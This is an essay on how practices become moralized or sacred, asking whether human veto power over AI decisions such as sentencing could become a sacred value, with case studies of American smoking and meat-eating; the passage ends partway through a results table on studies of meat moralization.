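# Moralization and the possible sacralization of human decision authority over AI

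## How a practice becomes moral and a value becomes sacred

Human final authority over artificial intelligence (AI) is the standing of humans to make, veto or reverse consequential decisions in which AI takes part. A judge has this authority when a computer system recommends a sentence that the judge may reject. People often defend such powers on the practical ground that the systems make mistakes and somebody has to catch them. But if a sentencing system came to make fewer mistakes than judges do, at a fraction of the cost, a court that kept the veto purely as a safeguard would have good reason to drop it.

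Most people would refuse to sell a vote or a child at any price. Psychologists call a value sacred when its holder refuses to trade it for any material benefit. Could human final authority over AI become sacred in this sense? Cultures have turned matters of taste into matters of right and wrong before, and researchers can describe fairly exactly how that happens. Whether such a change would be welcome in the case of AI is a separate question from how it would happen and how anyone would recognize it.

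### Moralization

Moralization is the process by which people come to judge as right or wrong something they had treated as morally neutral. The psychologist Paul Rozin, in *The Process of Moralization* (1999), described it as the conversion of preferences into values, "both in individual lives and at the level of culture". Individuals can moralize a practice that their culture has not. In *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* (1997), Rozin, Markwith and Stoess judged that a small minority of Americans had moralized eating meat, but that no major public institution had yet endorsed their view. Rozin and Singh, who surveyed cigarette smoking soon afterwards, thought its moralization had gone much further.

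People don't have to defend a preference, so someone who likes eggplant and dislikes olives, in an example from Rozin and colleagues, has no reason to collect arguments about it. On Rozin's account, when a practice is moralized, governments and other institutions take an interest in it and can restrict it, and scientists are encouraged to do research that supports the moral view. Individuals feel entitled to censure people who continue the practice. They internalize the attitude, holding it as part of who they are and keeping to it without outside pressure. Parents pass it on to their children more reliably than they pass on tastes. People also look for further reasons to believe what they already believe, and they sometimes come to find the practice disgusting.

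Some of that list is prediction. When Rozin and colleagues compared people who had given up meat for moral reasons with people who had done it for their health, the moral vegetarians offered more reasons and reported more disgust. The researchers had also expected them to dislike the taste of meat more, but they did not. The researchers knew of no data on whether moral vegetarians are more successful at passing the habit to their children, and relied on earlier work showing that families transmit values better than preferences. For the judge's veto, internalization and transmission would matter most, since they could keep people attached to it after the practical reasons had gone. Disgust seems less likely to play a part, because it is easier to feel revulsion at ash or raw meat than at a change in court procedure.

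The process also runs backwards. Rozin and colleagues called the reverse "amoralization" and saw it happening in American attitudes to divorce and marijuana.

*The Process of Moralization* proposes that moralization can start with a strong emotional experience, such as watching a slaughter or losing a relative to lung cancer, or with reading a book about animal rights. The surrounding culture also seems to matter. The paper lists a predominantly Protestant culture, harm to children, and an association with people whom society already stigmatizes. The last condition suggests that a practice can come to be seen as immoral partly because of who does it.

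Moral piggybacking is moralization by linking a new matter to a moral principle a person already holds. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) credit the idea to Rozin in their review of the field, *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, and illustrate it with meat. Someone who has always thought killing wrong, but has always eaten beef without a thought, one day connects the two, without having to be persuaded of a new principle. Smoking seems to have been moralized the same way, since passive smoking let people apply the existing rule against harming others to cigarettes.

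Piggybacking depends on which principles people already hold. Rozin and colleagues thought that American morality centred on the denial of rights and opportunities, while morality in Hindu India also covered purity, so more things could be moralized there. In the case of the judge's veto, people might already hold that whoever punishes must be able to answer for it, or that an accused person deserves a hearing from another human being. Showing that they actually connect these principles to the veto requires evidence.

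The other common starting point is a moral shock, an event or image that stirs strong moral emotion. In an experiment by Wisneski and Skitka (2017), participants saw pictures of aborted fetuses, unrelated unpleasant things such as overflowing toilets, or office furniture, and then rated their moral conviction about abortion. Conviction rose only among people who saw the abortion pictures long enough to recognize them. In a follow-up study, disgust explained the effect, while anger and beliefs about harm did not.

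Abortion is a special case, however, because nearly every American knows that other people see it as a moral issue. Skitka and colleagues hypothesize that a brief shock can strengthen an existing weak moral view, whereas a plain preference first needs what they call moral recognition, which takes argument, repeated exposure and usually some piggybacking. If they are right, one shocking story about a criminal sentence decided by a machine would have a large effect in a country that already partly sees the human veto as a moral matter, but little effect in a country that sees it as an administrative procedure.

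### Measuring moral conviction

A moral conviction is an attitude that a person holds as a matter of right and wrong. The psychologist Linda Skitka measures it by self-report. In the fullest version of the measure that Skitka and colleagues print, participants rate three items on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much): how closely their feelings about a named issue connect to their "core moral beliefs or convictions", how far those feelings rest on basic questions of right and wrong, and how far they come from moral principles.

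Asking people whether they see an issue as moral has worked better than letting researchers decide, though it may look too simple. Skitka and colleagues point to a study of the 2004 US presidential election in which researchers classified abortion and gay marriage as moral issues and the Iraq war as a nonmoral one, without asking any voter. The items also distinguish moral conviction from strength of feeling, since a person can care enormously about a football club and see nothing moral in it.

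Skitka's theory distinguishes moral convictions from conventions as well as from preferences. Driving on the left is wrong in the United States and fine in Britain because the wrongness comes from a local rule. By contrast, across 21 issues, people with stronger moral convictions tended more to see their own position as objectively true (r = 0.50) and as applying everywhere (r = 0.44). Asking people about another country's courts would therefore help show whether they see the judge's veto as a moral matter. Someone who supports the veto at home because the law requires it, but doesn't mind that a foreign court has none, is treating it as a convention.

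People with strong moral convictions are also less willing to compromise. In economic games adapted to represent political bargaining, participants who moralized an issue took more aggressive positions against an opponent who disagreed with them. Related findings pose a problem for human final authority because they concern procedures. Skitka and Houston told participants about a criminal defendant who was either executed after a fair trial or killed by a vigilante. When participants were sure of the defendant's guilt, they thought the death equally fair in both cases. The trial affected their judgment of fairness only when guilt was unclear.

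The judge's veto is itself a procedure, since it determines who makes the decision but not what the decision is. A citizen who is morally certain that a defendant belongs in prison may not care much whether a judge or a machine imposes the sentence. Moral conviction would protect the veto only if people attached it to the human's authority itself. That attitude is different from strong feelings about crime or punishment, so researchers would have to measure it separately in a survey.

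### The sacred as a collective status

People can hold a moral conviction and still compromise it for something else they value. Many people think lying is wrong but would lie to save a life, or even to spare a friend's feelings. Scholars use "sacred" to describe a firmer commitment, but they use the word in two ways that differ more than they first appear to.

The older use of "sacred" comes from sociology. In *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life*, Durkheim (1912) defined religion as beliefs and practices that concern sacred things, those "set apart and forbidden", and that unite their followers in a single moral community. God does not appear in the definition. He was looking for what all religions share, and thought he could see it most plainly in the totemic clans of Australia, each of which had an animal or plant as its emblem.

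Durkheim argued that the awe a small animal inspires comes from the group rather than from the animal's physical qualities. Most of the time, clan members live scattered and busy with ordinary work. At intervals they gather, and as they dance and shout, each person feels carried along by a force larger than themselves. The force is real, since it is the effect of the crowd on its members, but they attribute it to the emblem in front of them. Durkheim called religious forces "only transfigured collective forces". Prohibitions then keep the emblem away from everyday use, so people may not eat it, touch it or, in some cases, look at it. Further gatherings renew the feeling, which would otherwise fade.

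Durkheim never visited Australia and relied on other people's field reports, which are weak evidence for a theory about all of religion. His definition has held up better than the ethnography. It also applies well beyond churches, and he extended the idea to the individual human being and to the festivals of the French Revolution.

Sacralization, in this sense, is the collective process by which a community sets a thing apart, guards it with prohibitions and honours it in shared rites. If the judge's veto were sacralized, no sentence could take effect without a human's decision, even in trivial cases where the check wastes time. An official who quietly let the system run alone would be disgraced, whether or not anyone came to harm. People would affirm the rule in a public ceremony. Courts already have plenty of ceremony, including robes, oaths and rising for the judge, but all of it developed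 around the law and the court, at a time when no machine could have taken the judge's place.

### The sacred as a refusal to trade

Psychologists adopted the word "sacred" to study individuals. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) follow Durkheim in defining a sacred value as one to which a "moral community" gives "infinite or transcendental significance", which rules out comparison with ordinary goods. But they measure how individual people react when somebody proposes a trade.

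Trading a sacred value for an ordinary good such as money is a taboo trade-off. Trading one ordinary good for another, as in buying a house, is routine. A trade-off between two sacred values, as when one life can be saved only by losing another, is tragic. Philip Tetlock and his co-authors, who write that "to compare is to destroy," argue that taboo trade-offs cause outrage because of what making the comparison reveals about a person. Someone who works out what a friendship is worth in dollars has shown that they are not much of a friend, even if they then decide against selling.

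In one study, 228 people read a story about Robert, who manages care at a hospital. In the taboo version, Robert can spend a million dollars either on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he has one liver and two dying boys. Participants also learned whether Robert decided quickly or after long thought. In the taboo version, outrage on a seven-point scale was highest (5.71) when he thought for a long time and chose the hospital's other needs, and lowest (1.51) when he quickly chose to save Johnny. When he saved Johnny after long thought, outrage was about 3.4, so people held the deliberation against him even though he made the right choice. In the tragic version, participants judged the slow decision more kindly than the quick one.

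What people hold sacred also varies with their politics. In another experiment in the same paper, student activists rated deals such as buying votes, body organs or the adoption rights to orphans. The deals outraged socialists, liberals and conservatives, but libertarians hardly minded them.

Human final authority looks most vulnerable where a taboo trade-off can be redescribed as a tragic one. For anyone who holds a judge's veto sacred, giving it up to save the court money is a taboo trade-off. Giving it up so that fewer innocent people go to prison is a tragic one, because justice is at stake on both sides, and people respect careful thought about it. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people who react to a taboo trade-off with outrage will often go along with it once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. Advocates of better AI systems could easily find a tragic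 description, and it might well be accurate.

Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca reached a similar idea by studying decision-making. *Protected Values* (1997) uses "protected value" for what Tetlock calls sacred, and suggests that such values are absolute rules about actions, whatever the consequences. Lim and Baron give the example of a person who, when asked how many species people should allow to go extinct each year, answers none, under any circumstances. One sign of such a rule is indifference to quantity. Someone who holds the judge's veto as a protected value would consider removing it in one case about as wrong as removing it in a thousand.

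Baron and Spranca also supplied the question that most later surveys of sacred values build on. In a four-option version, adapted here to the judge, researchers would ask how people feel about courts letting a sentencing system's decisions stand with no judge able to overrule them:

1. This definitely needs to happen.
2. I do not object to this.
3. This is acceptable only if the benefits are great enough.
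4. Courts should not do this, no matter how great the benefits are.

Only the last answer counts as a sacred value. People who choose "only if the benefits are great enough" may be strong opponents and score high on Skitka's items, but they have said they would accept a trade-off.

Choosing the last answer may not show that someone treats the veto as absolute. Taken literally, that answer implies that the veto has infinite worth, and Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is a coherent idea. Baron and Leshner tested whether protected values are as absolute as people claim and found that people often abandon them when challenged. They add that some people profess such values as a bargaining ploy. Tetlock and colleagues concede in a footnote that people's choices may differ from what they declare.

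A harder test of whether a value is sacred is to offer people something in exchange for it and see how they react. In the backfire effect, adding a payment or a threat makes people who hold a sacred value more opposed to a deal. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*, by the psychologist Adam Waytz, describes research by Jeremy Ginges and colleagues with Israelis and Palestinians who refused any compromise over land or the return of refugees. An offer of money raised their outrage and their support for violence, but their opposition fell when the other side gave up something sacred of its own. Bluffing would not easily produce this pattern, because a person holding out for a better price should become more willing to deal when the price improves.

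### From preference to collective sacred status

Put together, these literatures describe four standings that the judge's veto might have.

| Standing | What it would look like for the judge's veto | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | People like having a judge check the system and do not mind that others feel differently | Ratings of comfort or liking; people switch when the alternative is cheaper or better |
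| Moral conviction | People think it wrong to remove the veto, abroad as well as at home | High scores on Skitka's items, with the veto as the named issue |
| Sacred value | People refuse any material benefit in exchange for it | The "no matter how great the benefits" answer; anger at an offer; a backfire effect |
| Collective sacred status | A community forbids removal, punishes attempts and honours the veto in shared rites | Laws and their enforcement, the fate of violators, ceremonies, what institutions did when the veto became costly |

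Not everyone separates moralization from sacralization. Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues write of moralization as raising issues and objects to "a moral and sacred standing", as if the two happened together. Separating them makes it possible to notice when something becomes moral without becoming sacred. The order can also vary. A child who grows up saluting a flag learns the rite and the prohibition first, and acquires the refusal from them. Nearly all the psychological evidence comes from one-time measurements or short experiments, and Rozin and colleagues ended their paper by hoping that someone would document moralization as it occurs.

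A survey can show that people hold a sacred value, because it can record whether each person refuses to trade that value away. Collective sacred status is a fact about a community, so individual refusals are not enough to establish it. Every citizen might privately refuse to give up the judge's veto, whatever they were offered, yet there might be no law protecting it, no penalty for an official who switched it off, and no occasion on which people affirmed it together. They might not even know that others agreed. Conversely, a state can guard a monument with ceremony and criminal penalties while much of the population privately finds it boring. Researchers could ask people whether such laws and rites exist, but respondents would then be reporting on their community rather than their own values, and it would be better to examine the laws and rites directly.

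### Judging AI wrong and holding human authority sacred

Moral objections to AI are distinct from reverence for human authority, though the two are easily confused. An illustrator who boycotts image generators because companies trained them on artists' work without permission has moralized AI, but may have no opinion about who should have the last word in a courtroom. A court administrator with no moral objection to AI might happily use an AI sentencing system every day, yet resign rather than let it run without a judge.

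They also want different things. People absolutely opposed to AI say it should be prohibited whatever its risks and benefits, and a prohibition would leave no AI decisions for a human to overrule. Human final authority makes sense only where people keep using the systems. A high score on a survey of moral opposition to AI is therefore weak evidence of how people view the human veto. It could be stronger evidence if people condemned AI because it takes decisions away from humans, but a researcher would have to ask for their reasons. The research is also young, and *Moralization*, a review by Zhang (2025), lists the era of AI among the topics for future work.

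### What to ask of each case

Historical cases are more useful than surveys for studying the collective part of the process. The eight cases here range from cigarette smoking to today's moral opposition to AI, and the same four questions apply to each.

What triggered the change? It might have been a medical finding, a photograph, a war or a government's decision to make something an issue, and it may have worked as a moral shock or through moral piggybacking. Which person, group or institution was the carrier that spread the moral claim? A claim backed by a church or a ministry has schools, budgets and a calendar to support it, while a claim made only in newspaper columns does not. How long did the change take? One person can change within minutes of seeing a picture, while a culture may need decades, so an answer has to state which of the four standings the practice had at the start and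 at the end. How durable was the result? Some of the best evidence comes from times when people had to give something up to keep the value, because a value that nobody has yet given anything up for may turn out to have been only a preference. The rest comes from times when the value's first carriers died or lost power.

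## Cigarette smoking in the United States

Rozin used American cigarette smoking to illustrate moralization, and it remains the standard example. Film stars and doctors endorsed smoking through the 1950s, according to Psychology in Action's *When Health Becomes a Moral Issue*, and by the 1990s many Americans thought it disgusting, inconsiderate and wrong. Meanwhile, most smokers quit or died, and fewer young people started. The share of U.S. adults who smoked fell from 42.4% in 1965 (Richardson, 2026, *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025*) to 9.1% in 2025, the latest official figure (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026, *Early Release of Selected Estimates*). The dates don't fit very well with the idea that Americans stopped smoking because they came to think it wrong.

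### From ordinary habit to moral failing

Americans had already tried once to make smoking a moral issue. Allan Brandt's *The Cigarette, Risk, and American Culture* (1990) describes a crusade against "cigarette fiends" in the early twentieth century. Henry Ford paid for an anti-smoking journal and told its readers that almost any criminal would turn out to be an inveterate smoker. By the First World War, about thirteen states had passed laws prohibiting or regulating cigarette sales. The reformers used moral and medical arguments interchangeably because they saw no difference between them. Their crusade failed, which is partly why smoking was an ordinary habit in the 1950s. Yearly consumption per person rose from 49 cigarettes in 1900 to 4,318 in 1965, helped by mass production and by advertisers who sold smoking as a sign of independence.

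On January 11, 1964, US Surgeon General Luther Terry presented a 387-page report on smoking at a televised press conference. His advisory committee had found that the death rate from lung cancer was 1,000 percent higher among men who smoked than among nonsmokers. The committee had done no new research, and polls showed that most Americans already associated cigarettes with cancer. But the government had now taken a position, and the tobacco companies could not easily dismiss it, since Terry had let them reject any candidate for the committee.

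For the next fifteen years or so, public policy treated smoking mainly as a danger to the smoker. Congress required a mild warning on packets in 1965. A lawyer, John Banzhaf, forced the television networks to show anti-smoking advertisements for free, and consumption per head fell from 4,197 cigarettes in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970. By the late 1970s, however, campaigners had met an attitude that Brandt sums up as "It's my body and I'll do with it as I please," and other people had little reason to condemn smokers for a risk they chose for themselves.

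In the 1980s researchers published evidence that second-hand smoke raised the risk of lung cancer, and a Surgeon General's report endorsed it in 1986. Smoking could no longer be defended as a risk only to the smoker. Even someone who believed firmly in the freedom to take risks could now object to a smoker at the next desk, because the person breathing the smoke had not agreed to the risk. In 1985, 90 local communities had laws restricting smoking in public places, and by mid-1988 there were 320. According to Gallup, smoking was first banned on domestic flights in 1988, on those under two hours. By early 1990 the ban covered nearly all domestic flights.

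A 1988 Surgeon General's report described cigarettes as addictive, and according to Brandt, the image of the smoker changed from the rugged Marlboro man to a weak and irrational addict. Harvard University and the City University of New York decided to sell their holdings in cigarette companies. On Rozin's account, this kind of institutional support distinguishes moralization in a culture from the scruples of a few individuals. In 1989, 26% of adults smoked.

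### Disgust across three generations

Rozin and Singh (1999) looked for the same change in individual attitudes. They surveyed people from three generations about their disgust at smoking, beliefs about its health effects and moral judgement of it. People who condemned smoking morally also tended to find it disgusting, as Rozin's theory predicts. Health beliefs alone could hardly explain why only some Americans condemned smoking, because by then most agreed it was dangerous. In 1990, 94% told Gallup that smoking caused lung cancer, and the share has stayed around nine in ten since.

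Comparing generations is a sensible substitute when nobody asked the question in 1950, but a survey taken at one time cannot show that anyone changed their mind. If grandparents judged smoking more leniently than students did, they might have kept the attitudes of their youth, or people might grow more lenient with age. Many of the heaviest smokers in the oldest generation had also died before a researcher could survey them.

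The correlation between disgust and condemnation has a similar weakness. People might condemn smoking because it disgusts them, or they might start to notice the ash and smell after condemning it. Some nonsmokers may have easily accepted both the moral and the medical case against smoking because they had always hated the smell. Researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly over years to establish which came first.

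### Rozin's conditions and the smoking record

Rozin thought that Protestant culture, stigmatized groups and harm to children promote moralization. *The Process of Moralization* also mentions health concerns, including addiction, and Rozin and colleagues add harm to people other than the smoker. Some of these conditions fit the history of smoking better than others.

Protestantism is the weakest explanation. The United States was mostly Protestant in 1950, when smoking was fashionable, so its religion cannot explain why attitudes changed when they did. Helweg-Larsen (2014), in *Does Moralization Motivate Smokers to Quit?*, surveyed representative samples of smokers in the United States and Denmark and also found that the Danes moralized smoking less, although Denmark has a Lutheran national church. This is weak evidence, because it compares only two countries and Danes are not very observant.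 Protestant ideas of self-denial probably did give the early anti-smoking crusaders much of their language, but their crusade failed, unlike the later one.

Rozin's condition about stigmatized groups fits only the later part of this history. When more than two in five adults smoked, smokers were not a stigmatized minority. After 1964, educated people quit faster. Between 1974 and 1985, the smoking rate fell from 28% to 18% among college graduates, but only from 36% to 34% among people without a degree. So smoking was already more common among people with less social standing before the 1986 report, as Rozin's condition requires. This timing does not show that anyone condemned smoking because of who smoked. College graduates who had quit no longer had a habit to defend, and they may have had more influence over workplace rules and local laws.

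Harm to children may strengthen an objection that people would make on behalf of anyone who has not agreed to the risk. Ford's generation worried loudly about boys who smoked, but cigarette use still rose. California later introduced the world's first smoke-free bar law after a campaign that featured testimonials from bar workers, who were adults in a place with few children, according to UC San Diego. But when researchers there analysed survey answers that 1.5 million Americans gave between 1992 and 2022, they found that support for smoking restrictions was consistently strongest for hospitals and playgrounds.

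Describing smoking as an addiction could have either reduced or increased moral condemnation of it. Smokers seem less to blame if they cannot stop. But the 1988 report also encouraged people to class nicotine with drugs they already condemned, which is a different kind of moral piggybacking. A tobacco industry spokesman objected to the comparison, saying he had never heard of anyone "mugging an old lady" to buy cigarettes.

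Harm to others is the explanation that best fits the dates, and tuberculosis offers a parallel. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik (2022), in *Moralization and Mismoralization in Public Health*, report that before 1880 doctors and the public thought the disease was hereditary, and many people regarded spitting as merely disgusting or ill-bred. Once people understood that tuberculosis was contagious, they saw spitting as a threat to others, and health workers campaigned against it with talk of "salvation" and "crusade". Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik say that smoking, too, became immoral as people came to see it as damaging to health, but this leaves out the roughly twenty years in which most Americans knew about the damage and still regarded smoking as the smoker's own business.

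### Perceived harm and disgust

Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2025) tested the role of harm directly in *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, which reports five studies with a total of 2,055 American participants. They first built a questionnaire that separates harm to oneself, to specific other people and to society. They then asked 700 people how much they saw poor health as harmful in each of these ways, and how much they saw health as a moral issue.

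Only perceived harm to other people predicted moralization. With the other measures held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in perceived harm to others was associated with an increase of half a standard deviation in moralization (standardized coefficient β = 0.50). The coefficients for perceived harm to oneself and to society were 0.00 and 0.05. A general tendency to feel disgust also had no additional predictive power. In a further survey of 196 people, belief that poor health harms others predicted the moralization of seven out of eight specific issues, including smoking cigarettes (β = 0.47) and smoking marijuana (β = 0.33), but not access to health insurance.

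Moral judgment could be the cause of these correlations rather than the effect, since someone who already thinks a habit immoral may look for people it harms. So Pratt and colleagues also ran two experiments. In one, 196 participants read about Jordan, who goes to a crowded festival while ill. Jordan's illness was either extremely contagious or harmless to others, and Jordan either looked normal or had oozing boils. Contagiousness accounted for 34% of the variation in how much participants moralized Jordan's behaviour, and the boils for about 0.2%.

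The other experiment used sleep medication, which hardly anyone moralizes. Participants read about a person starting or stopping the medication, and then learned that the choice either caused or prevented 2,000 traffic deaths a year. Average moralization rose from 1.49 to 1.70 on a five-point scale. Every participant read one of the two claims, so there was no control group, and some of this small rise may have come from answering the same moral questions twice. The direction of people's judgements is more informative. They judged the choice morally worse when it caused deaths and better when it prevented them.

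The festival experiment is a stronger test of harm than of disgust, because boils are a symptom that Jordan cannot help, whereas smokers produce the smell and the ash by choosing to smoke. Researchers also disagree about the role of harm in moralization generally. *Attitude Moralization*, a review of two experiments and a field study, argues that moralization is probably not rooted in perceptions of harm, and in Wisneski and Skitka's abortion-picture experiment, disgust explained the effect. Schein, Ritter and Gray, in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, reply in effect that disgusting acts seem immoral to the extent that they also seem harmful. Disgust and perceived harm are often hard to separate. In *The moralization of obesity*, people who moralized obesity more strongly felt more disgust at obese people and also thought obesity more dangerous to health.

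The dispute may be smaller than it looks, at least for smoking. Rozin and colleagues themselves traced the moral case against cigarettes to the harm that smoke does to other people, and described disgust as an emotion that moralization draws on. Harm to others could have turned smoking into a moral issue, and disgust could then have made the new attitude harder to give up. This is my reading of evidence gathered at different times and with different methods, but it fits the order of events in the 1980s.

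### Did moralization cut smoking?

*America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook* (Stobbe, 2026) attributes the long decline in smoking to cigarette taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, public education and changes in the social acceptability of smoking in public. Only the last is close to moralization, and much of the decline came before it. In 1985, 29% of white and 35% of black Americans smoked, which implies an overall rate of around 30%. So roughly three-quarters of the fall between 1964 and 1989 had already happened when the 1986 report appeared. Fear of cancer is enough to explain much of that earlier fall.

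The years after the report also do not fit easily with a simple account in which moral disapproval caused people to quit. In Gallup's polls the decline levelled off from 1989, and the smoking rate moved between 23% and 28% until 2004. If disapproval were a powerful reason to quit, the rate should have kept falling during this period. Perhaps the people who found quitting easy had already quit, and the rate would have risen without the disapproval, but the national figures cannot show whether this is true.

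Helweg-Larsen came closer to a test by questioning the same smokers twice, six months apart. Danish smokers who moralized smoking more at the start had cut down more by the end, but moralization did not predict any reduction among the Americans. American smokers already faced strict rules and plenty of disapproval, so their private moral views may have had less additional effect.

The case that moralization changed the law is stronger. UC San Diego credits California's law against smoking in bars to earlier campaigns that changed attitudes, and its researchers found lower smoking rates in states where more people supported restrictions. But support may be higher in those states because fewer people smoke, and people can support a ban for reasons that aren't moral, such as smoke stinging their eyes. The laws also changed attitudes. Brandt thought that local bans had done more than any particular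 federal measure, because they created a social environment hostile to smoking. Moralization was probably both a cause and an effect: medical evidence started the decline in smoking, the moral argument helped to pass the bans, and the bans made smoking rarer and easier to condemn.

### The reversal of alcohol prohibition

American campaigners against alcohol had once gone much further. Protestant churches, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union and the Anti-Saloon League spent decades arguing that drinking was a sin and that saloons ruined the lives of wives and children. They won a constitutional amendment that banned the manufacture, sale and transport of intoxicating liquor from January 1920. Another amendment repealed it in December 1933.

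The temperance cause met nearly all of Rozin's conditions. It had a Protestant base, child victims and an addictive substance, and many supporters associated saloons with immigrants. Prohibition was still repealed. Millions of Americans had gone on drinking, criminals had grown rich by supplying them, and during the Depression legalizing alcohol offered the prospect of jobs and tax revenue. Opponents could also make a moral case against the ban, citing violence and contempt for the law. The amendment had written its supporters' moral view into law without persuading opponents to share it.

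Brandt found little support for an outright ban on cigarettes, even among the most aggressive later activists, and attributed this to the history of prohibition. Smoking laws mostly restricted where people could smoke and left them free to buy cigarettes.

### How far the change went

Evidence on second-hand smoke triggered the moral change by bringing smoking under the existing rule against harming others. No single shocking image seems to have been necessary. Surgeons general, doctors, health charities and consumer activists made the case, and local governments and employers joined them later. About 26 years passed between the 1964 report and the near-complete ban on smoking on domestic flights, but the moral change was quick once it began, with the number of local smoking laws more than tripling in three years.

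The result has lasted for more than three decades, but the Trump administration has eliminated one of the institutions that helped sustain it, the federal Office on Smoking and Health, along with the office's advertising campaign featuring former smokers. Smoking still fell in 2025, though it is too early to know what the cuts will do. Americans have not turned against smoke in general. Brenan (2026), in *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low*, reports that 17% of Americans now smoke marijuana and 11% smoke cigarettes, based on a Gallup poll whose figures differ somewhat from the official ones.

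For many Americans, then, smoking went from a preference to a matter of moral conviction, but it did not come under a sacred prohibition. Shops sell cigarettes legally, governments tax them, and in the late 1990s 46 states settled their claims against the largest tobacco companies for $206 billion. A community that held clean air sacred would have found that settlement hard to accept.

The moral case against smoking has also been helped by the fact that cigarettes have stayed dangerous. The case for a judge's veto over a sentencing system might lack that advantage. If it rested on the people whom machines wrongly send to prison, a system that made fewer mistakes than judges would weaken it. Concern for those people could even become an argument against the veto, since the participants in the sleep-medication experiment approved of whichever choice saved lives.

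## Eating meat

Nobody measured Americans' moral views of smoking while those views were changing, so researchers have had to reconstruct the order of events afterwards. Psychologists who study meat have recorded such changes as they happened. They surveyed the same people several times over weeks or months while teaching them what farm animals go through, and some participants came to see eating meat as a moral matter between surveys. Yet the share of Americans who are vegetarian is about as small now as it was in the 1980s.

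### Moral and health vegetarians

The first evidence came from people who had already turned against meat. In 1987, Rozin and colleagues mailed a questionnaire and a dollar to people who had answered advertisements on the University of Pennsylvania campus, and had a cashier at a natural-food store hand out more copies. Just over a hundred people who avoided meat or were reluctant to eat it gave usable answers. The researchers compared 36 who had first turned against meat for moral or ecological reasons with 26 who had done so for their health.

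Everyone rated 20 possible reasons for avoiding meat. The moral group's ratings added up to 67.7 out of a possible 100, and the health group's to 57.7. Seven of the reasons were moral or ecological and only four concerned health, which favoured the moral group, so Rozin and colleagues also added up the nine that were neither. The moral group still scored higher, but by less (28.5 against 24.9). Some of those nine reasons sound rather moral too, such as the one that killing and eating animals makes it easier for people to be violent. People with strong moral reasons were much more likely to think that meat changes the eater's character (r = 0.77), a belief similar to Henry Ford's about cigarettes and crime.

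The moral group also scored higher on disgust (9.9 against 6.9). One question asked people to imagine their favourite soup with a drop of meat broth in it, too little to taste. The more strongly people held moral reasons, the less they liked the soup (r = -0.55). The correlation was weaker for health reasons (r = -0.25). A drop that small hardly affects anyone's health, and refusing it saves no animal, so the reaction looks a lot like the indifference to quantity that Baron and Spranca treat as a sign of a protected value.

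Contrary to the prediction, moral vegetarians did not rate the taste, smell, texture and look of meat significantly lower than other vegetarians did (13.4 and 15.5). In earlier interviews that the paper cites, 48% of vegetarians had craved meat, and the moral ones were as likely to crave it as the others, though the cravings usually faded. A person can apparently find the idea of eating meat repulsive and still be tempted by its smell.

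Another of the original results is now in doubt. Moral vegetarians seemed to refuse a wider range of animal foods, scoring 23.8 out of 27 against 19.9. Nuijten (2025) reports in *Replicating the moralization of vegetarianism* that Gilad Feldman and co-authors recalculated the statistics while preparing to repeat the study and found that they did not support the difference. A reviewer confirmed this. The cause may only be a misprint. The original paper gives a standard deviation of 9.6 for the moral group, which is impossible on a scale from 9 to 27, and a value of about 3.5 would roughly reproduce the published result. Nuijten, who edited the review, accepted the plan for the new study in May 2025, before the team had collected any data.

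None of this shows whether disgust comes before or after a person gives up meat. *The relationship between meat disgust and meat avoidance*, a later review, points out that most studies questioned vegetarians who were already disgusted by meat. In the interviews that Rozin and colleagues cite, only 12% named dislike or repulsion as a reason they became vegetarian. If people remember their reasons correctly, this suggests that disgust usually comes later.

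### The push-pull model

To observe people coming to see eating meat as a moral issue, researchers had to start with meat eaters who did not already see it that way. *Understanding the Process of Moralization* (Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues, 2019) proposed a model of this change and tested it in three studies.

Moralization starts when someone encounters a morally charged stimulus, such as a slaughterhouse video or a remark from a vegetarian friend. The stimulus may stir emotions such as guilt and disgust. It may also lead to moral piggybacking, in which the person connects eating meat to a moral rule they already hold, such as a rule against cruelty. Either of these pushes can work alone or lead to the other.

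The pulls work against moralization. The person enjoys meat and may not want to be the awkward guest at dinner. They can tell themselves that cows don't suffer much or that humans have always eaten meat. They may also resent the pressure to see eating meat as wrong and reject that view more strongly, which psychologists call reactance.

Eventually the pushes and pulls balance, and the person settles at some level of moralization, which may be no higher than before. The next video, or just a memory of the last one, upsets that balance and starts the process again from that level. Repeated exposure can therefore gradually raise or lower how much someone moralizes eating meat.

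Feinberg and colleagues treat moralization as a continuum, which suits a five-point rating scale but is less suited to sacred values, because a person either refuses every possible trade or doesn't. Someone could moralize eating meat strongly and still eat turkey at Thanksgiving to please their mother.

### Three studies of people changing

The first study followed students through a compulsory introductory psychology course at the University of Toronto Scarborough. The professor often discussed animal suffering in his lectures, and halfway through the semester the students had to write a short piece on whether humans should eat meat. Of about 650 students, 611 answered at least one of three surveys, but only 135 answered all three. Of those 135, 48 moralized meat more as the semester went on, 40 had already moralized it at the start, and 47 hardly changed.

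Because students might have written what they thought their professor wanted to read, Feinberg and colleagues recruited American meat-eaters through a survey company for the second study. They sent participants three sets of videos about animal suffering over about a month, with a questionnaire before and after each set. The third study repeated this with frequent meat-eaters who had said at the start that eating meat was "not at all" immoral.

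The last three rows of the table give regression coefficients. Each is the average change in a participant's moralization score, on a five-point scale, when their own rating of the factor rose one point above its starting level.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | A semester of lectures | Videos over about a month | The same videos |
| People who answered every survey | 135 | 239 | 350 |
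| People who moralized | 48 (36%) | 57 (24%) | 46 (13%) |
| Moralizers' average rise from one survey to the next | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Guilt, disgust and similar emotions about eating meat | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Moral piggybacking | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Tastiness of meat | -0.12 | -0.55 | -0.09 |

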